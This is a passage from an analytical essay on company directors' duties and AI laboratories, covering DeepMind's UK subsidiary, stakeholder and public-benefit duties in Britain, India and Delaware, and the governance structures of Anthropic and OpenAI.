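DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company behind the Google DeepMind laboratory, shows how the duty works inside a large AI group. The company has a single share, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. Another British company, DeepMind Holdings, owns that share, and Alphabet is the ultimate parent. Companies House, the UK's company register, records that DeepMind Holdings has the right to appoint and remove the directors.

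The British company had two directors in 2024, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. The laboratory's best-known leaders, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, were not on the board. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (August 2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu had moved to California to lead Google's AI work and that Hassabis had shifted from chief executive to a strategic role as chairman. Bohan was still signing documents for the British company that summer, including a return on how long it took to pay invoices, according to the government's *Published reports* (2026).

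All of the company's £1,325m revenue in 2024 came from research and development for other Alphabet companies, at prices that included a profit margin. Its staff formally work for other Alphabet companies, which charged it £1,012m for staff and related costs. It made a profit of £174m, and Google LLC, an intermediate parent, promised to support it financially for at least another year. The gains from a successful AI product would therefore probably go mainly to the Google companies that sell it, while the British company would earn its research fee.

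The directors listed three principal risks: intense competition in a changing market, new laws that might reduce revenue or raise costs, and the failure of other Alphabet companies to attract and keep talent. They did not list the risk of an AI system causing serious harm, and the only contingent liabilities they described concerned tax. The same document includes an estimate of emissions from business travel and commuting, 7,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the directors could quantify harm to outsiders when they had to report it.

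Alphabet also publishes DeepMind's section 172(1) statement separately, under the title *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. In it the directors affirm that they acted in good faith and had regard to all six factors. They describe the company's mission as building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity", but they put this under the heading of reputation, community and environment, and do not present it as a purpose that replaces the benefit of the company's member. They write that the company's policies and processes effectively identify and manage the risks it faces. They do not mention catastrophic risk, safety testing or any particular decision.

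Some of the wording appears to come from a group template. DeepMind's statement for 2023 opens with the same words, and the opening of Google Payment Limited's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* for 2024 is almost identical, though that company is in a quite different business. The directors may well have discussed AI safety at length, but the statement doesn't show whether they did. Perhaps the most informative passage concerns business relationships, research collaborations and compliance. Management gives information on these subjects to the Alphabet board and shares it with the British company's directors.

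The accounts for 2025 might contain more information. They were due by 30 September 2026, according to CompTrack's company-data page *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, but searches had not found a copy by early December.

Because the company has only one member, "the benefit of its members as a whole" means the benefit of DeepMind Holdings and, through it, Alphabet. That member is a company, so the argument about members' lives does not apply. The argument about members' other investments is stronger here than for a company with scattered shareholders, because an accident could damage the rest of Alphabet's business and a sole member can tell the directors that it wants to avoid that. The directors could then consider a loss as large as Alphabet's whole value, far above the British company's £556m of net assets, but this would still leave out most of the harm to the public.

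Alphabet can also decide how much lawful risk the subsidiary takes. The Companies Act extends directors' duties to "shadow directors", whose instructions a board habitually follows, but under section 251 a parent company does not owe those duties merely because its subsidiary's board follows its instructions. Yi and Bohan would remain responsible for their own decisions, and Alphabet's approval would not excuse an unlawful one. Houghton owned every share in the chicken-catching company and was still personally liable, as Kingsley Napley (2020) point out.

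## Would a stakeholder or public-benefit duty give directors more room?

Under section 172, the directors of the hypothetical laboratory could not accept the £300m delay purely to protect the public. Several other duties would let them, and any British company can already adopt one of these if its members want it.

### Writing a purpose into a British company

A company's members can write a wider purpose into its articles of association, the company's rulebook, and section 172(2) then requires directors to pursue it. Changing the articles takes a special resolution, which needs at least 75 per cent of the votes cast.

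UK B Corps, which the non-profit B Lab has certified against its social and environmental standards, partly adopt a stakeholder or public-benefit duty. B Lab's model article for British companies keeps the members' benefit as one purpose and adds another, a material positive impact on society and the environment "taken as a whole". Directors may therefore give up profit for the public's sake. They do not have to rank one group's interests above another's, and outsiders get no right to sue. But "taken as a whole" also lets directors offset a harm in one place against a benefit elsewhere. This is awkward if they expect their AI system to cure diseases, because they could use that expected benefit to justify harms.

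An AI company could adopt tighter articles that commit it to developing AI without serious risk of mass harm and give that purpose priority over the members' benefit when the two conflict. Directors who believed the figures in the example would then have to accept the delay. The members could also add a flat rule, such as no release until an outside laboratory has tested the system. Section 171 requires directors to obey the company's constitution, and a breach of such a rule is much easier to prove than bad faith.

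The members can remove the purpose from the articles with another special resolution. Section 22 lets them entrench an article, for instance by requiring 90 per cent of the votes to change it, but they can still remove it if they all agree. Giving a charity or trust a special share with a veto over changes protects the purpose better. Members can also dismiss directors by a simple majority, although the new directors would be bound by the same purpose. When a company has a single member, as DeepMind's British company does, that member alone can decide whether to keep the purpose.

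DeepMind's leaders tried for years to get a more independent structure. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that they had sought, among other ideas, a legal form used by non-profit groups. According to people familiar with the plans, the founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. British law would have allowed some version of what the leaders wanted, but Google owned the company and had no obligation to agree.

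### Duties to several groups at once

A pluralist duty would apply whether or not the members wanted it. Section 166(2) of India's Companies Act 2013 requires directors to promote the company's objects for the benefit of its members as a whole, and to act in the best interests of the company, its employees, shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment. An Indian director may therefore give weight to harm to the community for its own sake. It is much less clear whether the director must prevent that harm, because India's Parliament did not specify which interest prevails when they conflict.

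In India, members and depositors can bring class actions, but the community cannot. A breach of duty is also an offence, with a fine of between 100,000 and 500,000 rupees, at most a few thousand pounds. Only the companies registrar, a shareholder or someone the government has authorised can start a prosecution.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, has proposed something similar for Britain. His Company Directors (Duties) Bill would require directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, its employees and the environment. The bill defines the environment to include the social environment. *Private Member's Bill seeks to broaden company directors' duties* (Butler and Briggs, 2026) interprets that as wide enough to cover the interests of society in general. On that reading, the public's £5bn expected loss would count in the directors' decision.

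The bill had its first reading in October 2024. By February 2026 it was awaiting a second reading, scheduled for the 27th, and the government had made clear that it would not support the bill. Butler and Briggs, writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, thought it unlikely to become law but said ministers might return to the idea by another route. Ministers had not done so by September, when the government's proposals on corporate reporting left section 172 unchanged.

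Wrigley told the Commons in July 2025 that the present duty had created a culture in which short-term financial performance overrides long-term sustainability. Butler and Briggs worry that under a stakeholder or public-benefit duty, directors might have to make highly subjective judgements about what is good for society, and courts would have to decide how much discretion to allow them. They also expect more claims against directors. But a stranger injured by an AI system still could not sue unless Parliament also changed section 170.

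The main objection to pluralism is that it makes directors harder to hold to account. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large investors, wrote in 2019 that "accountability to everyone means accountability to no one." A director of the invented laboratory could justify releasing its system by pointing to the patients it would help, or delaying it by pointing to the people it might kill, and neither decision would breach the duty. The Company Law Review rejected pluralism for much the same reason.

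A single objective holds directors to account less than the objection assumes. Shell's directors had only the members' benefit to serve, yet ClientEarth's claim against them failed at the permission stage. Courts can also handle duties to balance interests, since the UK Supreme Court already expects directors of a company near insolvency to weigh creditors' interests against shareholders'. The missing accountability could also come from outside the company. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues for strengthening outsiders' ability to contest an AI company's decisions. The objection holds if only members can enforce a pluralist duty, but it is much weaker if someone outside the company can enforce it.

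### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Delaware has let companies register as public benefit corporations since 2013. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit the company names in its certificate of incorporation. Nearly two dozen public benefit corporations have listed their shares or plan to, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

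No court had ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors until 29 July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, needed capital (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). Two existing investors provided it as convertible debt, which would raise their holding from about 25 per cent of the company to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued the independent committee that had negotiated the deal.

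Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control of it must seek the best price for shareholders. The Court of Chancery held that this rule cannot apply to a public benefit corporation, because it conflicts with the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. It then dismissed the claim under a statute that protects directors who meet a certain test. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) quotes that test, which requires a decision to be informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The shareholders had accepted that the committee was disinterested and complained only about money, not about how it balanced the other interests.

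Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a board which meets this test should have significant protection and flexibility. (Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its listing.) The protection would cover an informed board whether it accepted the £300m delay or weighed the public's £5bn and released the system anyway.

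To enforce the balancing duty, shareholders must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. ClientEarth's 27 Shell shares would have been far too few, but a modest investment fund could qualify. Members of the public cannot sue on this ground, because the statute provides that directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit.

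Applied to the £300m delay, the duties compare as follows.

| Duty | May directors delay purely to protect the public? | Must they? | Who can go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 172(1) | No | No | The company, or a member with the court's permission |
| Section 172(2), with safety ranked first | Yes | Yes, if they believe the figures | The same |
| India's section 166(2) | Yes | Probably not | The company, members and depositors; the authorities can prosecute |
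| Wrigley's bill | Yes | Probably not | Probably the same as section 172(1) |
| Delaware public benefit corporation | Yes | No, if the decision passes the statutory test | The company, or holders of 2 per cent or, if listed, $2m of shares |

Delaware's public-benefit form gives directors more additional room in America than it would in Britain. *Drakes Landing*, in a passage quoted by Gadinis (2026), describes directors of traditional corporations as working "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". British directors had more latitude than that even before the 2006 Act. In *Welfab*, for example, the directors turned down a higher offer to save their employees' jobs.

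### Anthropic's board, trust and founders

Anthropic is the largest test of the form so far. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company tells investors that it is "required to balance" their financial interests against the other two. Its stated public benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity." That is broad enough to support either delaying a release or going ahead with one that the directors think humanity needs.

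Anthropic's more original step was to change who chooses its directors. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares with the right to elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust can now appoint and remove four of seven directors.

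Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that all the main ways corporate law holds directors accountable push them to favour shareholders' financial interests, which works badly when a company can impose large costs on people who never agreed to bear them. The invented laboratory is such a company, because its members bear only 2 per cent of the loss from an accident. Legally permitting directors to protect the public will do little if the people who can replace them want something else.

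The founders also hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its listing, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The buyers cannot outvote the founders, but at that price about 24,100 shares would be enough to sue over the balancing duty.

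Shareholders may not be the biggest threat to an AI company's mission. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders, when the pressure comes from others around the company. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and did so in November 2023, but it reinstated him four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors.

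### Wide leeway and weak enforcement

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. She finds that all three, despite their quite different structures, resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest", largely because building AI takes so much capital. In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the report, she expects stock-market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission first, but also to give activists new ways to act through shareholder campaigns and securities law. Securities law may be the more useful of the two, because a misleading statement to investors is easier to prove than a director's failure to balance competing interests.

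Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also described Silicon Valley as an echo chamber in which people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. If she is right, a duty to benefit humanity may not restrain directors much, even when they take it seriously.

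It is also unclear who at Anthropic could stop a dangerous release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said he had not seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus for leaving that decision to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Gadinis views the company's rules and its openness about how it applies them more favourably, but thinks Anthropic remains exposed on monitoring because companies often hide their failures.

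OpenAI has a clearer power of veto. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorises the foundation's safety committee to halt a release. Stokel-Walker also reports doubts from Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law specialist, who points out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board.

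A state can also act for people who have no standing under company law. California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and had misled people about safety. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as a test of what counts as adequate safeguards. The allegations it describes do not depend on a director's duty to balance interests, so a state could presumably bring similar ones against an ordinary company.

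Anthropic answers its critics by pointing to its record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The founders' letter in the prospectus gives the example of the company holding back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily check how much the company lost through these choices, or whether the reputation it gained made up for the loss.

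### The six-week delay

A better example came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

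A month earlier, Mowshowitz took the prospectus to show that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay is evidence against both that reading and Lévesque's conclusion that financial interests always prevail, unless the delay also made commercial sense.

The six-week delay to the new model may well have been in shareholders' interests, so a board under section 172 could probably have made the same choice. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn, or about $7.8bn every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, the delay would cost about $1.6bn. Investors valued the company at $965bn in May, so the delay would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a ruinous theft or accident by about 0.16 of a percentage point. But if rivals used the six weeks to take 5 per cent of the company's value, the chance would have to fall by about 5 points.

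A British board would have other reasons to record in its minutes. Stolen weights would be a direct loss to the company. Anthropic's largest customers include banks and insurers, and Gadinis argues that it is selling them trust and predictability. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. Directors who honestly believed that these benefits outweighed the cost would be safe under section 172, even if they also cared about the public.

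The public benefit form lets directors say openly that public safety was a sufficient reason for their decision. It did not require Anthropic to wait, and an informed and disinterested board that had started training in November would very probably have had the same protection.

The difference would matter far more in a long pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A board bound by section 172 would struggle to argue that years without new models promoted the company's success for its members while competitors carried on. A board with a public-benefit duty could lawfully attempt such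 a pause, but the company would still have bills to pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn. If a British company with debts on that scale stopped earning, its directors would soon have to consider its creditors' interests, whatever purpose its articles set out.
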